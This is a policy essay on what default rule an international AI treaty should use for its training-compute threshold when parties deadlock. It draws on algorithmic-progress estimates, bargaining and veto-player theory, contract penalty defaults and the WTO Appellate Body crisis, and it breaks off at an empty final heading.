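# What should happen to an AI treaty's compute threshold when the parties cannot agree on revising it

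## What a compute threshold is and why leaving it unchanged changes its effect

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training an AI model above which a treaty or law applies a rule. Depending on the rule, a developer who wants to exceed the threshold must report the training, accept monitoring, ask for approval or drop the plan. Because AI technology improves every year, a treaty that uses a compute threshold needs a procedure for changing it. Such procedures usually require the parties to agree. The treaty's default rule is the provision that determines which threshold applies if they don't reach a decision.

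No treaty with a compute threshold exists, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent that. MIRI concedes in its *Summary* of the text that states will probably not leap to it "from a standing start". Whatever one thinks of its aim, the draft is useful here because it includes specific numbers.

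### Why drafters count computation

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. Engineers measure the amount of computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. In a mid-2026 listing by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP.

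Drafters worry about capability. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training, so they use computation as the "available proxy". A developer has to plan and pay for computation in advance, and more of it allows a larger model and a larger dataset, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links to better performance across a range of tasks. Inspectors can also check it, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft counts operations either as their equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format or as the raw total, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot shrink the count by switching formats.

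A ban on training above a compute threshold might make sense for decades, but the number itself can become outdated in a year or two. A treaty can therefore put the number in an annex, a technical attachment that the parties can revise by a simpler procedure than a full amendment. Scher and colleagues left their figures in the main text to make the draft concrete, but they call them guesses and expect a real agreement to keep such details elsewhere. They cite the precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves the specifics of nuclear inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

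### Caps and triggers

"Threshold" can refer to two quite different rules. Under a cap, the treaty prohibits training above the threshold. Under a trigger, the treaty allows such training but requires reporting, monitoring or approval.

The draft has both a cap, at 10^24 FLOP, and a trigger, at 10^22. For training above the trigger, a developer must hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP before starting, and must get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Training below the trigger does not have to be reported. A second cap, at 10^23 FLOP, covers further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and since the parameters of many are public, a treaty could not recall them and can at most forbid large modifications.

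The EU's AI Act, which is law, contains only a trigger. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model in that class by its own decision. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers.

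Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the EU AI Act's compute threshold dates from 2023, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. The published text still gives 10^25 floating-point operations, even though the Commission can amend the figure through a delegated act, a far easier procedure than negotiation among sovereign states.

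### A frozen cap loosens

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. If it triples efficiency every year, then after t years a training run of C FLOP achieves what would have taken C × 3^t FLOP at the start. After four years, developers under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could reach a capability that would have taken 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP when the treaty took effect. The limit would be 81 times looser, even though the treaty's text had not changed.

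By the same calculation, the parties would have to lower the cap to 10^24 divided by 81, or about 1.2 x 10^22 FLOP, to keep the permitted capability where it was. That is just above the draft's trigger. About two months later, a run of 10^22 FLOP, small enough to need no report, would match what a run at the original cap achieved in the first year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that the threshold for monitored clusters has to come down and that dangerous training will eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough for such training, governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible.

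Scher and colleagues set the cap a little below the compute used to train near-frontier models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 x 10^24 FLOP), partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. If training efficiency triples each year, a threefold buffer lasts only one year. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods, though how well that would work is very uncertain.

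The figure of 3x a year is convenient but now old. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first and historically the largest stage of training. Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by a later team that included Ho, combined many benchmarks into one capability scale and estimated about 6x a year. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, compared the models that reached each of a series of benchmark scores with the least training compute and settled on 20x. Epoch AI's 2026 literature survey, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10x when post-training (the later stages that refine a model) is included. The low figure in the table below comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025),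 which is based on experiments with older and newer model designs.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | A 10^24 cap after four years permits what this permitted at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Model design and training recipe, at 10^23 FLOP | 2.23x | not given | 2.5 x 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3x | 1.5x–64x | 8.1 x 10^25 |
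| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 2x–50x | 1.3 x 10^27 |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10x | 2x–50x | 10^28 |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models | 20x | 2x–200x | 1.6 x 10^29 |

The last column compounds each central figure for four years. This is crude, given how uncertain the estimates are, but it shows how much the choice of figure matters, since the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 6,000.

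Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher separates catch-up progress, which is how fast the computation needed for an existing capability falls, from frontier progress, which is how fast better methods improve the best models. Catch-up can be faster because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. Scher counts distilled models, but the main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes them. For a cap, catch-up is the relevant measure at first, because it determines how soon a training run below the threshold can match a model that once required a run above it. But catch-up has a limit, because distillation needs a stronger model to copy from and an effective cap prevents new ones from being trained.

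The data are also limited. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and benchmarks stop being useful too quickly to support a long trend. Scher's rates for individual capability levels range from about 2x to almost 30,000x a year, with a median of 16x and a weighted average of 57x. A commenter objected that these results depended on two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. The commenter withdrew the objection but still suspected that newer models look efficient partly because developers train them towards the benchmarks. At least one case looks clearer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its predecessor, Qwen2.5-72B, and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training computation.

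Scale also matters, perhaps most for a low cap. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that the big advances help far more in large runs than in small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, outperformed the older LSTM design by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 x 10^16 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might amount to only 20x. If so, part of the measured yearly gain came from developers scaling up designs they already had, and a cap would stop that part. Epoch AI, which calculated the 2.23x figure from this research, finds the argument suggestive but notes that it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, from experiments at or below 10^18 FLOP to runs of 10^23 FLOP.

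The past year has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates in October and got a rate equivalent to about 2.5x a year, with a range of roughly 1.5x to 7.5x. Half the weight in that pool goes to the cost of running models rather than training them, so the pooled rate bears only loosely on a training cap. Tadepalli also found that the underlying growth rates differ by an order of magnitude.

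A treaty drafter still has to assume some rate of progress. Under a working cap, developers could no longer distill from ever larger models or gain from scaling up, which suggests that progress would be slower than it has been recently, though improvements in post-training would counteract some of that slowdown. A planning figure of 3x a year is defensible on that basis, but it could easily be too low. There is much less doubt that a frozen cap would loosen than about how fast. Even at 2x a year, the bottom of most of the ranges above, it would loosen sixteenfold in four years.

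### A frozen trigger spreads

A trigger does not stop training runs from growing, and they have grown fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. An earlier Epoch AI summary gives a 90% range of 4x to 6x, and the group's 2025 projections used 4.6x. These figures are similar because measuring this growth requires only an estimate of the computation used to train each model, whereas measuring algorithmic progress also requires a measure of capability.

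If a trigger is set at the size of the largest training run and runs grow fivefold a year, the largest run will be 625 times the trigger after four years (between 256 and about 1,300 times, across the 90% range for growth). A rule written for one or two leading companies will then also apply to developers far behind them. This has already begun to happen with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model above it; by 2025, according to an estimate that MIRI cites, about 30 models had passed it, and Grok 4 used about fifty times as much compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the count will keep rising, and concludes that regulators must either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold.

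Growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs may slow. Longer training accounts for about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI estimates that around 2027 (90% range 2025 to 2029) runs will reach nine months, beyond which extending them further stops making economic sense. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by 2.5x a year, half the pace of the largest runs, and the runs cannot grow faster than the chip supply forever. If growth slows, an unchanged threshold would still come to cover more training runs, but later.

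Drift is the change over time in what a threshold permits or covers. A frozen cap thus becomes looser, because it permits more capable models, while a frozen trigger becomes stricter, because it puts more developers under supervision. Models just below a trigger also become more capable each year, which is a reason to lower it, while the growing caseload is a reason to raise it. Under a cap, a government worried about capability will want a lower number, while one with a growing stock of chips that it may not use for large runs will want a higher one. So the parties can disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold, as well as by how much, and a treaty that gives each of them a veto could easily end up with no revision.

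### What the treaty can provide instead

Drafters can choose among several default rules, and can combine some of them:

- The old number stays in force until all the parties agree on a new one.
- A proposed new value takes effect unless the parties vote it down, which in the strictest version requires even its supporters to vote against it.
- The number falls on a schedule fixed in advance unless a vote halts it.
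- The limit expires on a set date unless the parties renew it.
- A technical body sets an interim value, which applies until the parties decide.
- The threshold keeps a fixed distance from the largest training run so far, and so moves without a vote.
- The common number stays where it is, but any state may apply a stricter one at home.

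## How the fallback outcome shapes bargaining

Each of these default rules sets a reversion point, the threshold that applies if talks fail. Every party compares a proposed revision with the reversion point before agreeing, so the default rule affects the deals that parties reach as well as the periods when they reach none.

### Why a bad fallback helps whoever makes the offer

The basic theory comes from research on local budgets. In some American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote on it. If the residents vote no, the schools get an amount set by a legal rule, called the reversion point. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled such a vote, assuming that the officials want to spend as much as possible and nobody else can make a proposal. In their model, a voter accepts any budget at least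 as good for them as the reversion point, so the officials propose the largest budget that a majority will accept.

Suppose the median voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If a no vote leaves the schools with $8 million, this voter will accept up to $12 million. If a no vote closes the schools, the voter will accept up to $20 million. Officials can therefore extract more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal reached the conclusion, which they called seemingly perverse, that most voters may be better off if officials can impose some tax without asking them, because a no vote would then no longer close the schools.

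The model also applies to a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending residents will approve for a new one, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a larger project than any resident wanted.

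A later change to Oregon's school budget rules provided a test. School districts could spend a certain amount without a vote, calculated from a 1916 base that grew by 6% a year. In many districts the base was so low that schools were left with little or nothing if voters rejected the budget. From 1987 to 1990, a new rule guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by using the fallback amount as a threat.

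The Oregon result is useful evidence because it comes from real budgets and a real change in the fallback, but it is weaker evidence about states. Oregon's voters could only vote yes or no, while a government can make a counter-offer, bring in another issue or leave the treaty. The model also assumes a single vote and a proposer who knows what the voters want, whereas governments negotiate repeatedly and conceal their limits. The result supports the claim that a worse fallback gives a proposer more leverage, but a treaty drafter cannot use it to estimate how much more.

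### Two states and one cap

Suppose two states must both agree to any change in a cap on training compute. The cautious state wants 10^24 FLOP and the permissive state wants 10^26. Each judges a cap only by how many factors of ten separate it from the one it wants, whether higher or lower.

If the reversion point is anywhere from 10^24 to 10^26, the cap stays at that point, because raising it would make the cautious state worse off and lowering it would make the permissive state worse off.

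Now suppose the threshold becomes 10^23 if talks fail. The cautious state would then be one factor of ten below the number it wants, so it will accept anything up to 10^25, which is equally far above that number. The permissive state would be three factors of ten below its number, so it will accept any increase up to 10^26 and well beyond. Both prefer 10^24 to anything lower. The possible deals therefore run from 10^24 to 10^25, and within that range any change that helps one state hurts the other. If the threshold instead becomes 10^27 when talks fail, the same reasoning gives a range from 10^25 to 10^26.

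Where the outcome falls within the range depends partly on who makes the offer. The table shows what happens if only one state can make a proposal and the other must accept or reject it. A state that is indifferent between the offer and failure to agree is assumed to accept.

| Cap if talks fail | Possible deals | Result if the cautious state makes the offer | Result if the permissive state makes the offer |
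|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 10^23 | 10^24 to 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 10^24 to 10^26 | None | No change | No change |
| 10^27 | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 10^28 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 10^24 | 10^26 |

A harsher default can backfire on the cautious state, as the top row shows. A cap of 10^22 is much lower than even the cautious state wants, so if the permissive state controls the offers, it can demand 10^26 and the cautious state will accept. When the permissive state has that control, the cautious state does best with a default of exactly 10^24.

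If the talks were more even, the result would be different. A standard prediction for two equally skilled bargainers is the Nash solution, the deal that maximises the product of each side's gains compared with failure. With a fallback of 10^23, that deal is 10^24, the cautious state's first choice, because the permissive state has much more to lose if talks fail. So drafters need to know who will control the proposals before they choose a harsh fallback.

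To push the parties toward agreement, a harsh default also has to be worse for them than a compromise. Suppose the permissive state has learned to do so much with small models that it finds a cap of 10^23 as acceptable as one of 3 x 10^25. It will refuse any compromise below 3 x 10^25, the cautious state will refuse anything above 10^25, and the cap will stay at 10^23.

The option to withdraw changes which deals the two states would accept. Suppose the permissive state considers leaving the treaty about as bad as a cap of 3 x 10^24. It would leave rather than accept a cap of 10^23, so the cautious state has to compare each offer with having no treaty. If the cautious state considers that as bad as a cap of 10^27, the possible deals run from 3 x 10^24 to 10^26. Both ends of this range are higher than when neither state could leave. Making the default harsher puts no further pressure on a state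 that would already leave.

### More veto players, fewer possible changes

A veto player is a party whose agreement is needed for a change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used the concept to compare national constitutions, but his main results are geometric and apply to treaties too. Each veto player has a set of policies that it prefers to the existing one, and a change is possible only where all these sets overlap. Adding a veto player, or moving two veto players further apart along a line, can shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

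In the two-state example, adding a third state that wants 10^25 doesn't change the possible deals, because its preference lies between the other two. If the third state instead wants 3 x 10^23, any cap between 3 x 10^23 and 10^26 is stuck. If failure yields 10^23, the possible deals shrink to the range from 3 x 10^23 to 10^24. When the dispute is about a single number, a treaty can therefore admit many states with middling views with little loss of flexibility, but one outlier with a veto can block most changes. A national legislature that has to ratify each new number also has a veto.

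Tsebelis also notes that negotiating has costs, so parties will not pursue a slight improvement. When the overlap is small, they may therefore make no change. His analysis mostly assumes that the existing policy continues if the parties do not agree, but he says "default solution" would be the more general term. His theory indicates which changes are possible. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* points out that predicting which of them will happen requires knowing who makes the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal studied the proposer's role.

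### The joint-decision trap

So far the two states' preferences have been fixed, but algorithmic progress would shift them. Suppose the treaty sets the cap at 10^25, and both states care about the capability it permits rather than the number itself. If training efficiency triples every year, each state's preferred cap falls by two-thirds every year. After one year the cautious state wants about 3 x 10^23 and the permissive state about 3 x 10^25. The treaty's cap is still between the two, so the states still cannot agree to change it.

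The permissive state can get its first choice by refusing to negotiate. The compute threshold then stays unchanged for a little over two years. By the end of that period, it permits ten times as much capability as it did at the start, which is what the permissive state originally wanted. Only after that do both states want to lower it.

*The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) describes this kind of problem in West German federalism and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. The trap arises when member governments make common decisions themselves and must agree unanimously or nearly so. If they fail to agree when first negotiating a common policy, each remains free to act alone, so they will sign only if each expects to gain. Once they have signed and cannot easily leave, the old policy continues unless they agree to change it. As circumstances change, that policy may become a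 bad one even by its original standards, but a single government that still prefers it can keep it in place.

Scharpf's main European example is the Common Agricultural Policy, which guaranteed farmers high prices. It produced huge surpluses, which Europeans paid for as both consumers and taxpayers. West Germany had insisted on the high prices to protect its farmers' incomes, and its government, like the others, had vastly underestimated the cost. By the time the governments understood the problem, reform needed unanimous agreement. According to Scharpf, even the limited adjustments of 1984 required both the threat of British exit and the policy's approaching bankruptcy.

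Governments can sometimes get agreement by offering compensation. West Germany's federal government often had to improve the states' finances to win their support for national policies, and the federal share of public revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983. But Scharpf argues that compensation fails when a loss concerns sovereignty or when nobody can estimate its size. A compute cap would raise both problems. A government that forgoes a large training run doesn't know what the model would have been worth, and other governments don't know what harm they have avoided.

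Governments can also escape deadlock through what Scharpf calls problem-solving, pursuing a common goal while keeping the question of who bears the burden separate. A sense of shared vulnerability helps. Scharpf mentions small European states whose exposure to outside threats made consensus easier, and fear of advanced AI might have a similar effect. But problem-solving needs trust, and governments easily return to bargaining for their own interests. It works better when a majority vote remains possible, because a stubborn minority then knows it could be outvoted.

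Governments in the European Community also kept the trap in place, because they were more willing to accept a policy compromise they disliked than to weaken their control over future decisions. If the parties to an AI treaty behave the same way, a good default rule will be easier to get into the original text than to add during a deadlock.

Scharpf's evidence comes from only two political systems, and he notes that the Community had started to decide many routine matters by qualified majority. He also excludes associations that members can easily leave, so an AI treaty with a short notice period for withdrawal might escape the trap, though perhaps by losing members.

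### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

A veto can also stop a change that every party temporarily wants. Suppose the cap is 10^26 when an accident frightens both states. For one year, each wants a cap ten times lower than usual, so the permissive state wants 10^25 and the cautious state 10^23. Both would benefit from an immediate cut to 10^25. But after the scare, the permissive state will want 10^26 again, and the cautious state will veto the increase. The permissive state therefore rejects the cut, because it would gain for one year and lose by the same amount in every later year.

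Economists call a default an endogenous status quo when it is whatever the parties last agreed to. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, showed that parties disagree more often under this kind of default than under one set independently of their decisions. Under certain conditions, parties who care enough about the future never agree at all, even if their preferences are very similar.

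In a 2011 version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper use public spending as an example. During a recession, all parties may favour spending more, but fiscal conservatives resist because they fear that their opponents will block cuts when the economy recovers. In a boom, the opponents resist cuts because they fear that the conservatives will block increases in the next recession.

The model has two players who repeatedly choose between two policies. Random events shift what they want, and the policy changes only if both vote for the change. In one numerical example, both players prefer the same policy on average, and their immediate preferences conflict only 34% of the time. Yet they vote for different policies 77% of the time, because each is trying to protect the default it will want the next time their preferences conflict. If the players expect more disagreement, they expect the current policy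 to last longer, which gives them more reason to defend it and leads to more disagreement.

An example in the same version of the paper suggests that a treaty that makes tightening easy and loosening hard could lead to less tightening. Dziuda and Loeper consider three players choosing between two policies, under a rule that lets a simple majority adopt one policy but requires unanimity to go back. Under ordinary majority rule, the other policy would be in force 69% of the time. The biased rule is meant to discourage that policy, and would reduce the figure to 55% if the players ignored the future. When they take the future into account, it rises to 99.96%, because a player whose vote is needed for the change fears being unable to reverse it. These numbers depend on the values chosen for the example, and other values would give a weaker effect. Still, a government asked to accept a nearly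 irreversible cut in a compute cap would have the same reason to refuse.

Dziuda and Loeper's remedy is to fix the default in advance, so that today's vote cannot change it. An automatic sunset clause has nearly the same effect. In the accident example, both states would accept a one-year cut to 10^25 if the cap then returned to 10^26 without a vote.

But a lasting default can also be useful. In *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) modelled two parties that repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good and transfers to themselves. They compared a programme that continues until the parties change it with one that needs new approval each time. The continuing programme led to more spending on the public good, and under some conditions both parties could expect to be better off with it. If the fallback is zero, spending depends heavily on which party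 is in power and makes the proposal, and a lasting default protects both parties against that risk.

These results are compatible, because the 2014 model assumes stable economic conditions and Dziuda and Loeper's does not. In a follow-up, *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016) allowed the parties' preferences to change over two periods. Under those conditions, a lasting programme on its own was inefficient, because spending in the second period either depended on which party made the proposal or stayed at the first period's level.

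Adding flexibility solved the problem. In the two-period model, it was enough to let the parties combine the lasting programme with temporary increases or cuts that left the default unchanged. Over longer periods, they needed sunset clauses with suitable dates. When future conditions were unpredictable, they could agree on a rule that adjusted spending to those conditions. Canada similarly lets people receive unemployment benefits for longer where local unemployment is higher.

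The conditions around a compute threshold change, so a default that preserves the last decision is probably a poor choice. A treaty could easily copy temporary changes by letting the parties adopt a different cap for a year, after which the old one would return unless they agreed otherwise. A rule tied to conditions would be harder to copy because the parties would have to agree on how to measure them, and estimates of algorithmic progress already differ widely.

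### Defaults that are bad on purpose

Contract lawyers have studied a different use of defaults. When a contract does not cover some issue, a court fills the gap with a default rule. The encyclopedia entry *Contract Law* distinguishes two purposes for such rules. Some imitate what most parties would have chosen, so that those parties can leave the rule in place. Others, called penalty defaults, are meant to push the parties to write their own term.

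Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced penalty defaults in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. Boardman (2013) explains in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* that a penalty default is undesirable to at least one party, and that the threat of it is supposed to make the parties reveal information, to each other or to the court, when they contract around it.

Similarly, if the cap fell to 10^23 during a deadlock, the permissive state might have to explain which training runs it was planning and why they needed so much computation before it could get a higher number. That would help if the other state was refusing mainly because it suspected a secret military programme, but less so if both states already understood each other's plans and disagreed about the risk. In the two-state example nothing is hidden, so a harsh default works only by making failure to agree more painful.

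Contract law gives treaty drafters a useful idea but little evidence that it works. Two companies can write their own term before they sign, or decide not to do business, whereas a treaty's default would apply after the states had signed and then failed to agree. No court could reliably force those states to stay in the treaty. Boardman also notes that leading scholars disagree about which existing legal rules, if any, count as penalty defaults.

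In *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, Ben-Shahar (2009) presents a rival theory for terms such as price, which only divide the gains between the parties. No single price is the most efficient, so he explores filling a gap in the contract with the term the parties would have agreed on given their relative strength, which favours the stronger party.

A compute cap determines, among other things, which parties have to scale back their plans. In that respect, a default close to what the most powerful states would accept anyway has an advantage, because it gives them little reason to leave the treaty. But the cap also affects how much danger everyone faces, including states with no bargaining power, and a default that reflects the balance of power could leave that danger too high.

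## Keeping the old number until everyone agrees

The simplest default is to keep the old threshold in force until all parties agree on a new one. This is also the ordinary rule of treaty law, under which a treaty binds states only to what they have accepted.

### The case for consent

A legislature ratifying a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP knows what limit it is approving only if the number can't change without its own government's agreement. Otherwise, other states could later lower the cap to a number the legislature has never seen. The United States makes this argument about trade. *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), from the Office of the US Trade Representative, calls limits on what trade judges may decide vital to American sovereignty, because without them the country could become subject to "rules that the U.S. Congress has not approved".

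Developers also benefit, because they have to pay for computation in advance. Under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, a run of 8 x 10^23 FLOP that is legal when the company signs its contracts will still be legal when it starts, unless the company's own government agrees to a lower cap. Trade negotiators had similar concerns when they founded the World Trade Organization. Its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) calls dispute settlement central to the "security and predictability" of world trade, and forbids rulings that add to members' obligations or reduce their rights.

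The rule also prevents any government from using a deadline to extract a concession, because the old number stays in force if the deadline passes without agreement. For a compute cap, this protection is incomplete because a state that wants a looser limit can still gain by waiting.

Consent is a much stronger argument against giving someone else discretion over the threshold than against a formula that everyone could read before signing. A legislature that ratifies a schedule of falling caps has approved every number on it, which it has not done if it lets a committee choose the number.

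### How one member emptied a court

The WTO's experience shows how requiring unanimous agreement can affect the institutions around a rule. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts hears the case. The loser can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear an appeal. Its members serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once.

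The WTO's member governments, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, fill these seats by consensus, so any government present can block an appointment by formally objecting. Van den Bossche (2021), in *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body*, points out that the Dispute Settlement Body can never vote, although other WTO bodies can, at least in theory. Van den Bossche once chaired the Appellate Body, and so knows the system well but is hardly neutral about it.

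For two decades, the governments agreed on appointments, though the process grew more bitter. Hart and Murrill (2021), in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, a report for the US Congress, trace the first American refusals to the Obama administration, which opposed a Kenyan nominee in 2014. In 2016 the administration blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean, because it disliked rulings he had helped write. The governments filled Chang's seat later that year.

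From 2017, the Trump administration refused every appointment and reappointment. Chang's successor resigned that August. By May 2018, according to Bhatia (2018), who chaired the Appellate Body at the time, three seats were vacant and a proposal by more than 60 governments to start filling them had failed. More terms ended, and on 11 December 2019 only one of the three members needed to hear an appeal remained. That member's term expired on 30 November 2020, and the Appellate Body has been empty since.

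The United States only had to withhold its agreement while the terms ran out, without dismissing anyone or amending the treaty. A rule that nothing changes without agreement does not preserve the status quo when posts have fixed terms, because the reversion point for each seat is a vacancy.

Other governments had few ways around the refusal. They could not move the decision to the WTO's General Council, which can vote, because the Council sits as the Dispute Settlement Body when it handles disputes and must then follow that body's rules. The Ministerial Conference, the WTO's highest body, could in principle appoint judges by majority, but Van den Bossche considers this highly unlikely against strong American opposition.

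They also tried to make a deal. By October 2019, months of talks led by New Zealand's ambassador had produced a draft decision that addressed each of the main American complaints. The United States rejected it, objecting that nobody had discussed why the Appellate Body had felt free to exceed its mandate. The United States was also using its veto over appointments to bargain for other changes. Earlier that year, the US Trade Representative, Robert Lighthizer, had told a Senate committee that the crisis was "leverage" for wider reform of the WTO.

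On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies, according to the WTO's meeting summary, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). It was the 102nd time such a proposal had failed. Support has more than doubled since May 2018, to about four-fifths of the membership, but the proposal still fails because it requires consensus.

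### What the United States objects to

The American complaint is also about consent. The United States argues that governments agreed to a process for settling disputes under existing rules, and that the Appellate Body used it to make new ones. At the November 2026 meeting, the United States said it had identified 56 examples of this from 2000 to 2019. It called these breaches systemic and rejected the idea that the Appellate Body should operate fully while governments were still discussing reform.

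Many of the disputed rulings concern duties on imports that are subsidised or unfairly cheap. One line of cases restricted "zeroing", which means ignoring a foreign company's sales at or above normal prices when calculating how far it undercuts them. The USTR argues that such rulings limit its ability to protect American workers and companies. It also objects that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms ended, reviewed findings of fact, ruled on questions it did not need to answer and treated its own decisions as binding precedent.

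Some of this criticism has merit. Appeals took 141 days on average, and Van den Bossche concedes that the Appellate Body was wrong if it reviewed panels' findings about the meaning of a country's domestic law. But he argues that the United States never convincingly showed that the contested rulings misinterpreted the treaties. Hart and Murrill report that other members share some of the American concerns, while defenders of the Appellate Body blame vague treaty texts and a lack of resources. According to Comerma's *Litigating Rivalry* (2026), scholars still disagree about whether the main cause of the crisis was overreach by the judges, failures of governance within the WTO, or the collapse of the political bargain behind it.

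Consensus also contributed to the problem earlier. New trade rules need everyone's agreement too, and governments have adopted very few since 1995. Members therefore turned to litigation for what they could not negotiate, and governments that disliked how judges interpreted a rule could not correct it by changing the text. The United States then used its veto over appointments instead.

If the parties cannot change a compute threshold of 10^24 operations, they could argue instead about what counts towards it, for example whether a developer must include the computation used to generate training data. Whoever decides such questions can tighten or loosen the limit without changing the number, so governments that dislike the decisions will want control over who makes them.

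### Appealing to an empty body

The vacancies also let governments block panel rulings. A panel's ruling normally takes effect almost automatically, but under the WTO's rules an appeal suspends it until the Appellate Body has finished its review. A government that loses before a panel can therefore file an appeal that nobody can hear, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void". The ruling then never becomes binding, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

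In 2026 the United States avoided a WTO deadline by appealing. China had complained about the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that offers tax credits for clean energy, with a bonus for projects that use American steel, iron and components. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) recounts that the United States did not dispute that the bonuses broke WTO rules. It argued only that they fell under an exception for measures that protect public morals. On 30 January the panel rejected that defence. It recommended that the United States withdraw the bonuses by 1 October, as ARY News reported in *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The United States appealed on 23 February, so the deadline never became binding.

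In July 2026, Naidu counted more than thirty panel rulings that governments had appealed into the void. Developing countries filed more than half of these appeals. China and India were among the governments that appealed, although both had proposed ways to save the Appellate Body in 2018. Even governments that wanted the Appellate Body back found appealing into the void useful when they lost.

Van den Bossche (2023), in *Can the WTO Dispute Settlement System Be Revived?*, counts 29 panel reports issued between 11 December 2019 and September 2023. The losing side appealed 20 of them to an Appellate Body that could not hear the appeals, and only five became binding through the normal procedure. Governments also started fewer disputes, down from 39 in 2018 to five in 2020. The number rose to 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report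 says* (2026).

Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, calls the WTO's situation "messy but not catastrophic". Governments still bring disputes, panels still follow the Appellate Body's earlier decisions, and most trade continues under the agreed tariffs. A ruling that is not binding can also help the two sides settle. In November 2026, China and Türkiye asked the WTO to delay considering a panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles because they were still looking for a solution.

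Howse's argument is persuasive for trade, where a delayed ruling usually costs money and the parties can settle later. It would be less reassuring under a compute treaty. If a government can suspend any finding against it by appealing, a developer in its country may finish a training run that exceeds the cap before the dispute is settled.

### The interim arrangement

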